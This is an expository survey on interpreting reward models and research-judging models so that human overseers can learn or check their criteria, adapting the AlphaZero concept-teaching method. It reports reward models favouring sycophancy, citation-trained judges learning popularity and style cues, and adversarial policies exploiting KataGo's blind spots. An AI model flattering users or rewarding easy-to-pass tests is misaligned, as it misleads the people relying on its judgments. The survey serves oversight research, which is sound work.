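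Even an exact breakdown of a score can mislead about causes. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split the scores of two reward models into contributions from 64 parts of each network, then replaced each part's activations with those from the losing response. The parts that contributed most to the score were not the ones whose replacement changed it most. For one pair of responses, the last layer's main component contributed the most, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the first layer's main component had the largest effect.

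This experiment covered only three pairs per model. Replacing activations in the first layer also disrupts every later layer, so a large effect doesn't show that the model's preferences are in the first layer.

Nadaf also extracted directions for six named concepts. In one model, adding either the "confidence" direction or the "hedging" direction raised the score. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so both directions probably include something else that the model rewards, and their names don't reliably describe them.

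### Reward models built from named parts

Developers don't have to name features afterwards if they start with criteria that already have names. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) does this with attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The researchers had the same language model rank whole responses using the constitution as a guide, then chose the weights that best reproduced those rankings.

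With Gemma 3 as the language model, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. Models trained on the corrected reward were less likely to change their rating of a text when the user claimed to like or dislike it. The same bias is harder to remove from conventional reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports sycophancy in all five it tested, even on questions they otherwise got right, and describes it as resistant to simple linear corrections.

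The score depends only on the named criteria by design, but a language model still judges how sycophantic or harmful each response is, and nobody can read the causes of that judgment from the model's weights. The rubric is also not a readable copy of existing reward models. On requests where helpfulness conflicts with safety, the Gemma and Qwen versions agreed with conventional reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another, but agreement was lower on the other tests.

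### Predicting the next choice

An overseer who wants to predict a reward model's next choice needs a description of its behaviour that has been tested on new pairs. ARGO's rubrics have been tested this way and predict about three in four choices correctly, though a language model applied them rather than a person. Descriptions of the training data are less direct, because they predict what annotators would choose rather than what the reward model would. A complete account of the internal calculation would predict every choice, but a person can't weigh 192 features unaided, and an overseer using a computer to do it could run the reward model instead.

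If two proposals are already written, the overseer can also run the model to see which it prefers. Predicting its preference is useful for proposals that nobody has written yet, and as a test of whether the overseer understands the model well enough to notice when it favours a proposal for a bad reason.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that reward models frequently give contradictory preferences when a text changes in ways that preserve its meaning. If a paraphrase reverses a preference, no criterion about the content can predict both choices, which limits how accurately any description based on content can capture a reward model's preferences.

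### New criteria and teaching

None of these studies found a criterion that people had no word for, and most of the methods would have discarded one. Movva and colleagues dropped features that no description fitted, Chen and colleagues dropped objectives that judges couldn't score from a description, and ARGO can produce only criteria that a language model can write down. A criterion without a name would affect choices that the descriptions don't explain, such as the quarter that ARGO's rubrics get wrong, but noise and familiar criteria that the method missed also affect those choices.

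Reward models trained on ordinary people's choices may not contain many new criteria, because they have no equivalent of the game results that took AlphaZero beyond human judgment. The surprises so far have been in how much weight familiar qualities get, as with the votes against sustainability.

No study taught a criterion to people and then tested them on new choices. The closest was another experiment by Chen and colleagues. Participants saw examples of how a language model's responses had changed during training, then chose the objective behind the change from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time with examples selected by Obj-Disco and 25.5% of the time with random examples; guessing would get 25%. If everyone who didn't recognise the objective guessed, only about one participant in five recognised it, even though the objectives were familiar. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's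 puzzles had no list of options, but they were experts and also saw worked solutions.

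## How would the method be applied to a model that judges research?

Several teams have built models that predict which research will turn out well, and a few have done better than experts. What people could learn from such a model depends on what its developers counted as success, such as citations, publication in a prestigious journal, a higher benchmark score or one person's approval. Concepts extracted from a model that predicts citations, for instance, could at best show an overseer what gets cited.

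### Predicting citations and journals

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Judge on 720,341 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had at least eight more citations. The model reads the two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. Training rewards correct predictions.

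The researchers tested the model on each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was correct both times, so tossing a coin would score 25%. The most accurate version has 30 billion parameters:

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
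| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, scored 81.6% on the first test, so a strong language model can predict citations almost as well without this training. The pairs in that test were also fairly easy, since one paper in each had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

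Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge as a reward model to train a language model that proposes follow-up ideas. Three other language models compared the trained model's ideas with its ideas from before training, and preferred the new ones in 81.5% of cases. With a reward model that had no citation training, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on learning from citations. The researchers didn't test whether any of the ideas worked in practice.

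*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used journal prestige instead. The researchers turned published articles into short pitches without methods or results, and trained models to predict which of four tiers each article's journal belonged to. In management research, models that named the tier directly were right 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 40% for a model trained to reason in writing first. If this holds in other fields, the most accurate models of research value may give no reasons for their judgments, which would make a method for looking inside them especially useful.

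### Predicting results

Experimental results are closer to what an overseer wants to know. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reads two ideas from conference papers and predicts which did better on a set of benchmarks. The system combines a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 such pairs with a program that retrieves related papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with much smaller models and 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards.

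An AI system can also use a prediction of this kind to choose which experiments to run. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) studies a research agent that writes 15 candidate programs at a time but can run only one. A language model with no special training picks that one through a knockout tournament. In 1,000 past cases, individual models chose the better of two candidates 65% to 67% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% when the model first saw the results of pilot experiments lasting up to five minutes. With the model choosing, with or without pilot results, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it otherwise reached in 24.

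Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose a series of experiments on a fixed problem. The model being tested only designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate model writes the code, so programming skill has little effect on the score. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and compared the predictions with the simplest forecast, that each experiment will score the same as the one before it. Some error is unavoidable because repeating an experiment doesn't give exactly the same score, but the best models eliminated about half of the simplest forecast's avoidable error.

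### Predicting one person's taste

A research-value model can also learn what a particular researcher likes. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD students and three language models each rate 2,000 AI-written research ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. When the first student rated two ideas differently, that student's model predicted the preferred one 76.6% of the time. The second student's model predicted the first student's preferences almost as well, at 74.7%, so most of what the first student's model had learned was common to both students.

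Gu and colleagues used these reward models to train personalised idea generators. In two sets of 30 comparisons, the students preferred their own generators' ideas to GPT-4.1's 19 and 17 times. The combined result, 36 of 60, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15, recalculated from the published counts).

A model of one person's taste is unlikely to contain criteria that are new to that person. It could still be a good test case for the extraction method, because the person could check whether an extracted concept matches what they care about.

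### Are the models better than experts?

Teaching experts a model's concepts would make little sense if the model judges research worse than they do. Three studies compared a model's accuracy with that of people in the same field. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the task was to choose between two proposals for AI safety research, and the right answer was the proposal that experienced safety researchers had clearly preferred.

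| Task | What decided the right answer | Best model | Experts | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ideas in language processing | Benchmark results | 64.4% | 48.9% | 50% |
| Management research pitches | Journal tier | 59.2% | 41.6% (majority vote) | 25% |
| Two AI safety proposals | Other researchers' preferences | 60% | 77% | 50% |

The first two models had trained on thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test, while the experts had no such practice. This matters most for the journal tiers, because Gong and colleagues found that experts roughly agreed on which pitches were better but placed the boundaries between tiers differently. Part of the model's lead may therefore come from having learned where the boundaries were. On the simpler task of choosing the better of two pitches, training raised one model's accuracy only from 76.0% to 84.3%. The safety comparison instead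 favours humans, because the models had no special training and the right answer was by definition what people preferred.

In TasteVal, the best human attempts took 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37, with 24 experts taking part). But the problems were fixed and gave quick, clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of both models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also had a language model classify 540 submissions by originality, and it found no component new to the literature in any of them. The best model's advantage therefore seems to come from choosing and combining familiar ideas well.

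Other results are less favourable to the models. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models read recent papers, propose five follow-up experiments at a time and rank them. Separate models then attempted all 415 experiments, and a panel of language models judged the results. The top-ranked experiment was the most valuable in its set more often than a random pick would have been. But the rankings weren't clearly better than taking the experiment the model had written down first.

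*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could anticipate a whole field's research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature published through 2025, and the researchers compared these with 2026 papers from four fields. They used the similarity among the 2026 papers as the human level. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem than on the approach. Eleven reviewers who didn't know which documents were AI-written rated the proposals' chance of success at 50 out of 100, compared with 71 for the human papers. But none of the six models was among the strongest available, and writing a good proposal is a different skill from recognising one.

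The best source of concepts would be a model trained on experimental results, because that is the kind of model that has clearly beaten experts. Researchers would also need to be able to read its activations. Only OpenAI can do that with GPT-4.1, but another team could train an open model on the same kind of pairs.

### Carrying the chess method over

None of these projects was designed to extract concepts from a model's activations and teach them to researchers. The closest is Foster and colleagues' analysis of what their models wrote while choosing between programs. The models chose more accurately when they referred to earlier results or to whether the code was correct. But the reasons a model states may not be the ones that determine its choice.

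Most steps of the chess method have a counterpart in research:

| Chess | Research |
|---|---|
| A position | A proposal, with its goal and any earlier results |
| The value, a forecast of the game's result | A score that forecasts how the proposal will turn out |
| A line the search chose and one it rejected | A proposal the model prefers and one it rejects |
| Positions where the final network and an earlier version favour different moves | Pairs where a stronger model overrules a weaker one |
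| An early version of AlphaZero as the student | The weaker model as the student |
| Puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions | Pairs of past proposals with known outcomes |

The two activities differ in ways that could make the method fail, but the table is enough to plan a first experiment.

### Start with familiar criteria

Researchers looked for human concepts in AlphaZero before they looked for new ones, and the same order makes sense here. A linear probe could test whether a model's activations reflect a proposal's novelty, its feasibility, the popularity of its topic or the prestige of its authors.

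Each criterion needs labelled proposals. Topic popularity is easy to measure as the share of the previous year's papers on the same subject, and prestige as the number of citations to the authors' earlier work. For soundness, which is close to feasibility, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,099 machine-learning proposals with reviewers' scores. The AlphaZero probes used 100,000 positions, so a probe trained on so few proposals could easily miss a criterion that the model represents.

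A probe might detect prestige even in a model that never sees the authors' names, because well-known laboratories may favour certain topics and phrases. Tong and colleagues checked for this with pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist. Citation training still improved accuracy on these pairs, so prestige can't explain the whole gain. But prestige could still affect Scientific Judge's preferences when the authors differ.

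The baselines would be probes on the same language model before it was trained on research outcomes, and probes trained on random labels. A general-purpose language model probably already represents a topic's popularity, so finding that a research-value model represents it would show little by itself. Steering the model along the probe's direction would show whether its score depends on that direction.

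The method could also test the reasons a model gives for its choices. In one published example, Scientific Judge correctly predicted that a paper on an optimisation algorithm would get more citations than one on generating training data. Its stated reason was that optimisation algorithms stay relevant for longer. If steering the model's activations towards "lasting relevance" didn't raise a paper's chance of being chosen, that reason would be doubtful.

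Finally, a regression could predict the model's scores from all the familiar criteria, as McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value from human chess concepts. The best places to look for unfamiliar criteria are the pairs where the regression fails to predict which proposal the model prefers, although many of these errors will just reflect noise.

### Looking for unfamiliar ones

A chess network produces one list of activations per layer for each position, but a language model produces a separate list for every word or word fragment. The last list, produced after the model has read the whole proposal, is the natural one to use because reward models usually compute the score from it. It also helps if the model scores each proposal separately, as Gu and colleagues' reward models do. Scientific Judge reads two papers together and then writes about them, so its activations for one paper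 may depend on the other.

Next, researchers need pairs on which a stronger model disagrees with a weaker one and is right. The 30-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge was right on 82.7% of the 1,000 main test pairs and the 4-billion-parameter version on 77.3%, so only the larger model was right on at least 54 pairs. AlphaZero's search confirmed that one line of play was better than another, and here the recorded outcome can confirm which choice in a pair was better.

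Some of these disagreements will be accidents of training. Keeping only the pairs on which several separately trained models agree would remove many of those. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) found that language models often prefer a different research direction from the one a paper's authors chose, and that different models share some of these preferences. A shared preference is a better candidate for a concept than one model's quirk, but it could also be a shared bias.

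Finding the concept vector is the step that changes most. Two chess rollouts can be compared after every move, but two written proposals can be compared only once. Researchers would therefore have to combine many pairs of proposals, and decide which pairs involve the same concept before they know what the concept is. One solution is to train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected proposals, as Movva and colleagues did with ordinary chatbot responses.

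Foster and colleagues' research agent is a closer parallel to chess. It keeps a tree of programs, each modified from an earlier one, with each program's score. Researchers could compare a successful branch with an abandoned one at every step, as Schut and colleagues compared rollouts.

The same filters would apply with small changes. To test teachability, researchers would train the weaker model on pairs that share the concept and check whether it improves on new pairs. A second copy of the weaker model, trained on pairs for a different concept, would be the control. To test novelty, experts could rate the same proposals on all the familiar criteria. If those ratings predict how strongly the concept is present, people already have words for it.

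### An invented example

In this invented example, a team wants to reduce the mistakes a language model makes when it summarises long reports. Proposal A is to train the model on 50,000 more summaries. Proposal B is to use a fashionable new tool to find out whether the model overlooks passages or misreads them, and then train the model to avoid whichever mistake is more common.

A weaker research-value model scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.6. A stronger one scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.1, which by the Bradley–Terry formula gives B a 65% chance of being better. The team tried both, and B removed twice as many mistakes. The pair qualifies because the two models ranked A and B differently and the result matched the stronger model's ranking.

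Suppose the layer has two activations. The second tracks how popular the topic is, and nobody knows what the first one tracks. The activations are (3, 4) for B and (2, 2) for A, so the difference is (1, 2). As in the chess example, the method looks for the smallest weights (a, b) that score the preferred proposal higher by at least 1:

a + 2b ≥ 1

The answer is (0, 0.5), which is pure topic popularity. A second pair concerns an old method of correcting spelling, and this time the preferred proposal has the less popular topic. Its activations are (4, 1), against (3, 2) for the rejected one, which adds another condition:

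a − b ≥ 1

The smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0), so popularity gets no weight. With only the first pair, the researchers would have mistaken popularity for an insight. They should therefore choose pairs in which the familiar criteria conflict.

To check that the model uses this direction, they add it to the activations for proposal A and see whether the proposal's score rises from 0.5. They then collect other proposals with a high first activation and look for what these have in common. The common feature might be that the team would know what to do next after each experiment, whatever the result. Good researchers already value that, so they would be learning how much weight to give it. If no description fits, researchers would have to learn from the pairs themselves, as chess players did from AlphaZero's puzzles.

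### A test with people

The grandmaster study had no control group and counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. A study with researchers could fix both problems:

1. Recruit researchers from one field and have each judge a set of past pairs, to measure how accurate they are at the start.
2. Assign them at random to two groups. One studies pairs that share an extracted concept, and the other studies the same number of random pairs. Both groups see the model's choice and the real outcome.
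3. Give everyone new pairs. In half of them the two proposals differ strongly on the concept, and in the other half they don't.
4. Score the answers by outcome, and record agreement with the model separately.

The control group accounts for anything people learn just from practising with feedback, such as how the outcomes are measured. If the concept group does better only on pairs that involve the concept, its members have probably learned it. If they agree with the model more often but aren't right more often, they have only learned to imitate the model.

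The researchers must not limit the test to pairs that the model judged correctly. On those pairs, the model's choice always matches the real outcome, so scoring by outcome would again reward agreement with the model.

Citations would be a poor measure of outcome, since participants may remember which paper became famous. Benchmark results are better, and *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* already supplies 1,585 test pairs. But the pairs come from published work, so they leave out most ideas that failed completely. Kanke's 415 experiments don't have this gap, because every proposal was tried, but language models judged how valuable the results were.

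### How many people would it take?

The number of judgements each group needs depends on how much the concept helps. If accuracy is p₁ in the control group and p₂ in the concept group, with an average of p̄, the standard formula is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

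| Control group | Concept group | Judgements needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47% | 74 |
| 49% | 64% | about 160 |
| 60% | 70% | 356 |
| 49% | 57% | about 650 |

The first row shows the improvement in the grandmaster study. An improvement that large is possible only if participants choose among several proposals, since guessing between two is right half the time. The second row shows what would happen if teaching raised language-processing experts from their measured accuracy to the model's. The last row shows what would happen if teaching closed half of that gap. It is probably the most realistic of the four, because people are unlikely to learn enough from a few dozen examples to match the model.

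The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. If each person judges m pairs and the correlation between any one person's answers is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs each and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, which raises the number of judgements from 356 to about 694 per group, or 35 people.

Seventy researchers is more than the 24 and 25 experts that two of the studies above recruited, but it is feasible, since Gong and colleagues recruited 48 journal editors and board members and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The junior group's majority vote was about as accurate as the senior group's (40.8% vs. 41.6%), so the participants wouldn't all have to be leaders in their field.

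## Where does the comparison between chess and research break down?

Concept extraction is easier in chess than in research. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because Elo ratings directly measure how well someone plays, and they note that new ideas are harder to validate at the frontiers of science or medicine. Some differences between chess and research only make the method require more resources, while others limit what an overseer could safely do with the results.

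### Slow results and poor proxies

A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the program can play a thousand more. It may take years to find out whether a research idea is good, the experiment that tests it may fail because of a bug, and often the only available measure of its value is a proxy such as citations. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the number of citations it is expected to receive over an unlimited future, but they can count only the ones it has so far. They acknowledge that some influential papers get few citations at first.

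Random errors in the record are the smaller problem. Suppose the record has the wrong winner in a fifth of all pairs (an invented figure). A researcher who picks the better proposal 70% of the time will seem to be right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. One who picks it 80% of the time will seem to be right 68% of the time, so a real difference of ten percentage points shrinks to six. By the earlier formula for sample sizes, a study would need about 990 judgements per group instead of 293 to detect the difference, which is much more work but still possible.

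A proxy that is consistently wrong in one direction is worse, because more data won't correct it. Kanke's study shows how this can happen even when results arrive within an hour. Each research agent set its own threshold for success before its experiment ran. Four of them tested the same idea about one paper, and all three reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

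The two models that usually set a stricter statistical test met their own thresholds in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for two models that rarely set one. A research-value model trained on these successes could learn to rate experiments higher when their tests are easier to pass.

Researchers can avoid much of this by working where good measurements exist. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn scored every submission on a continuous scale, using test data that the model choosing the experiments never saw. The comparison with chess holds fairly well for tasks like these. But an overseer needs the least help with them, since running the experiment would often settle the question.

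AI safety research is at the other extreme, because much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Baig and colleagues had to use researchers' preferences in place of results. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only strongly held preferences. Concepts extracted from a model trained on these preferences could teach people what other researchers like, but nobody could yet check whether the concepts lead to better research.

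### Who is wrong when the model and the expert disagree?

When a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move, the grandmaster had probably missed something. A research-value model hasn't earned the same presumption. Suppose a model picks the better of two options with probability m, a person does so with probability h, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it's the model is:

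m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

The table applies this to two of the earlier comparisons between models and experts, with an invented chess case for contrast:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Human accuracy | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (invented figures) | 98% | 70% | 95% |
| Two ideas in language processing | 64.4% | 48.9% | 65% |
| Two AI safety proposals | 60% | 77% | 31% |

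In language processing, about a third of the model's apparent insights would be mistakes. With the safety proposals, more than two thirds would be, at least judged by what experienced researchers prefer. If people and models tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often, and when they do disagree, the more accurate side is even more likely to be right.

General-purpose models give even less reason for confidence. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares automated evaluations of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings and reports that none matched the experts well. The three language models used as judges scored most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale. These were 2025 models with no special training, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained on outcomes.

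However, researchers can keep only the disagreements in which the recorded outcome supports the model's judgment, instead of relying on its average accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 31% of disagreements and the record is wrong in 20% of them. The model is then right in 0.31 × 0.8 / (0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2) = 64% of the disagreements that researchers keep. A concept that accounts for many of these cases is even more credible. Researchers can't do this for the safety proposals, which have no recorded outcomes.

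Stability is a weaker check. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* gave models a research goal, the results so far and two possible next steps, one from the original research and the other from a similar paper. Models that consistently preferred the step from the similar paper mostly kept that preference when the prompt changed. Such a preference is worth explaining, but it could still be a consistent mistake.

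This objection will probably weaken first in research with quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the best models' efficiency relative to experts, measured by the computing time they need, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. The objection rules out learning from many of today's models, but the method could still work with a better model.

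### A proposal has no rejected continuation

AlphaZero's search provides rejected lines that start from the same position as the chosen one. The two lines differ by only a few moves, so there are relatively few possible reasons for the choice. Two research proposals can differ in topic, length, method, vocabulary and cost, so a preference between them can have more possible reasons. A low score also doesn't show what is wrong with a proposal, whereas a rejected line shows how the play goes wrong.

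Researchers can construct closer comparisons. In Tong and colleagues' training procedure, a language model writes several ideas based on the same paper, and Scientific Judge compares each with all the others. A group of eight ideas would give 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons. The candidate programs in Foster and colleagues' research agent also all address the same task. People can also add a pilot experiment to a proposal and change nothing else. In chess, it's much harder to change one feature of a position without changing others.

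Kanke's data have an advantage over AlphaZero's rollouts because they include results even for the experiments that agents ranked last, while AlphaZero's rejected lines have only the search's own estimates. But Kanke's data cover only 415 experiments, and each had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, so they can't show which ideas would have succeeded in a longer project.

Research-value models may also be easier to explain than AlphaZero in one respect. AlphaZero's move depends on both its network and its search, so no single set of activations contains the whole explanation. A reward model that reads a proposal and immediately outputs a score has no search, and everything that determines the score passes through its activations. A model that writes out its reasoning first loses much of this advantage. The lack of rejected continuations therefore mainly makes good pairs harder to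 collect, and it does little to weaken the case for applying the method to research preferences.

### What counts as absent from human work?

The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with human games, which AlphaZero had never been trained on. By contrast, most of what a language model contains about research comes from people's writing. A criterion missing from one collection of papers may appear in another, or in unpublished advice from supervisors to their students.

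One solution is to divide the literature by date, as Zhong and colleagues did when they compared models' proposals with papers from 2026. Two of the six models finished training before 2026, so they couldn't have seen those papers. The other four might have, but they matched fewer of the human ideas (14% of the human level, against 26% for the two older models). Dividing by date can show that an idea was new at the time, but not that the criterion behind it was new, since people often use old standards to find new ideas.

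Novelty may also be a bad sign in research. AlphaZero's unfamiliar moves came from an exceptionally strong player. In Zhong and colleagues' blind review, proposals that matched no 2026 paper scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that matched one. Each group had only 48 proposals, so some of this gap may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. A filter that keeps whatever people don't do could keep many ideas they had good reasons to avoid.

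A model trained on human writing might still learn a pattern no individual has noticed, because it combines evidence from more papers than anyone could read. Tong and colleagues trained a version of Scientific Judge only on computer science papers, and it also became better at predicting citations in mathematics and physics, so some of what it learned must apply across fields. The novelty test proposed earlier, which uses experts' ratings on familiar criteria, could show whether people already use what it learned.

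Whether a concept is new to humans hardly matters for oversight. An overseer needs to know if a model gives far too much weight to a fashionable method, even though fashion is a familiar concept. The difficulty of defining "absent from human work" therefore mainly weakens claims to have discovered new knowledge.

### Ideas lose value when others pursue them

A research idea is usually worth less once someone else has tried it, whereas a sound chess move stays sound however many people have played it. Suppose each attempt at an experiment independently has a 50% chance of producing a useful result. The first team adds 0.5 useful results on average. The second adds something only if the first failed, so it adds 0.25, and the eighth adds less than 0.004. Eight teams running the same experiment can expect about one useful result in total, while eight teams running different, equally promising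 experiments can expect four.

AI models already tend to propose similar experiments. One paper in Kanke's study describes a faster way to generate text and argues that the method is correct. The four larger models each worked on this paper once alone and once as a team, and all eight times the first experiment they wrote down was the same check of that argument. Overall, 44% of the proposed experiments matched lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written from the papers alone.

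Overseers who all learned a model's criteria might approve the same experiments. Similarly, the strongest Go professionals converged on the same corner patterns after superhuman programs appeared. This probably did them little harm, because a good pattern still works when many players use it.

One possible remedy is to give the model information about how many groups are already working on an idea, so that its score can take crowding into account. Zhong and colleagues tried something similar with research agents, giving them a list of the most common tasks and methods in a field and how often each occurred. In a test on automated research, they counted how many kinds of task the proposals covered:

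| What the agents had | Kinds of task covered |
|---|---|
| No information about the field's structure | 36 |
| List of common tasks and methods | 39 |
| An assigned topic | 125 |
| An assigned topic and access to other agents' proposals | 192 |
| (Human papers, for comparison) | 200 |

Assigning topics had a large effect, while information about crowding had almost none. This test used a single model, and covering more tasks did little to bring the ideas closer to those in human papers. The result still suggests that teaching different concepts to different overseers would work better than teaching everyone the same concepts and warning them about crowding.

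Some concepts will also last longer than others. "Choose experiments whose result will settle what to do next" should remain useful for years, while "work on this new kind of model" may be bad advice within months. The proposal could still work, but researchers would have the extra work of retesting concepts regularly on recent outcomes.

### A false concept can be easy to teach

The teachability filter measures whether a student learns to make the same choices as its teacher, regardless of whether those choices are right. A bias can therefore pass the filter as easily as an insight, and perhaps more easily, because many biases are simple.

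A judge trained on citations is an obvious source of false concepts. In the example Tong and colleagues published, Scientific Judge's stated reasons include the topic's relevance and "citation momentum". Overseers who learned to judge this way would get better at predicting citations, and they might mistake that for better judgement. If they then approved more work on popular topics, more papers on those topics would cite one another, and the next model would learn the same preference from citation data that favoured it even more strongly.

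Tong and colleagues partly addressed this worry by testing the model on 245 pairs of papers matched by topic. Citation training still raised accuracy by at least 8 percentage points, so the popularity of broad topics can't explain everything the model learned. Other superficial cues might explain some of the rest.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) examines one such cue, writing style, by giving language-model judges the same research ideas in different styles. It concludes that style influences the judges too much. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes another cue from a pilot study, in which a model judge treated a citation as evidence that an idea wasn't original. A student could easily learn that rule from examples, and researchers who followed it would have a reason to hide their sources.

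The best protection is to test a concept on pairs of proposals in which the one with the suspected cue, such as popularity, had the worse outcome. If people who learned the concept choose the popular proposal and it fails, the concept is probably harmful. But someone has to suspect the cue before they can design the test, and in Go a serious weakness went unsuspected for a long time.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

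KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals have used it to analyse their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that programs trained specifically to beat KataGo succeeded without playing strong Go, by exploiting positions that it misjudged. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness in the three years since KataGo's release.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix this weakness. They studied versions of KataGo that had trained on examples of the difficult positions, put another version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a Go program with a different type of network. Each defence failed against newly trained opponents. The first stopped the original attacker completely, but after further training that attacker won up to 92% of its games.

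Most of the successful attacks exploited the same general weakness, which amateur players can easily learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a simple feature of the board. They suspect that self-play causes this failure, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely explore such positions. Research-value models may have a similar gap, since published papers contain few ideas that failed completely.

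Those tests ended with a KataGo network from May 2024, which lost more than half its games to the newest attacker even when it searched extensively before each move. KataGo has continued to train since then, so its weaknesses may have changed.

KataGo's loss to a human in July 2026 doesn't mean that it is no longer superhuman, because the human had large advantages. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone handicap and won 2–1. The handicap alone gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start. He also had five hours for the deciding game, while the program had 20 seconds per move. The report describes a calm contest over territory, so he probably didn't rely on the blind spot.

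A model's blind spot may be the absence of a concept. In Schut and colleagues' terms, the missing concept belongs to H−M, the knowledge that only people have, while their method searches M−H, the knowledge that only the model has. There may therefore be no vector to extract and no prototype to teach. An overseer could learn every concept in a research-value model and still not find out what it lacks.

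People don't lose what they already know by studying a model, so the danger is greatest when they start to defer to it. They can also look for blind spots, as the Go researchers did, by training another system to write proposals that the model scores highly but that fail. Checking each attack took a few minutes in Go, but in research it could take a failed project. False concepts and blind spots are a more serious problem than noisy data or missing rejected lines, because they could leave overseers with worse judgement than they had before.

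### Teaching needs some concepts, oversight needs the rest too

Learning three good ideas helps a chess player even if they never learn a hundred others. Partial understanding is riskier in overseeing research, because an overseer who understands three of a model's criteria may still approve a harmful project if they missed a fourth.

The chess method discards about 98% of the candidate vectors, nearly all of them at the teachability filter. This is reasonable for choosing good lessons, but a criterion that is hard to teach can still determine which experiment gets a month of computing time. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that they found only a subset of AlphaZero's concepts, and that they looked for a single concept behind each plan although a plan may involve several.

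The earlier example of the two proposals shows what an overseer would be missing. Proposal B scored 1.1 and proposal A scored 0.5. B's first activation, which had no name, was higher by 1, and its second activation, topic popularity, was higher by 2. Suppose the model multiplies these by 0.4 and 0.1 to compute the score. B's lead is then:

1.1 − 0.5 = 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 + 0.2

Someone looking for a lesson would extract the first activation and could ignore the second. But an overseer should know that a third of B's lead comes from its popular topic.

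A real layer has thousands of activations, and researchers will have described only some of the directions that matter. They can still measure what they have left out. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, as it is in many reward models, and w is the list of weights. Researchers can rewrite w as a combination of the concept vectors they understand, v₁, v₂ and so on, plus a remainder, u:

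w = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + u

If z_B and z_A are the two proposals' activations, the lead is then:

r_B − r_A = a₁v₁·(z_B − z_A) + a₂v₂·(z_B − z_A) + … + u·(z_B − z_A)

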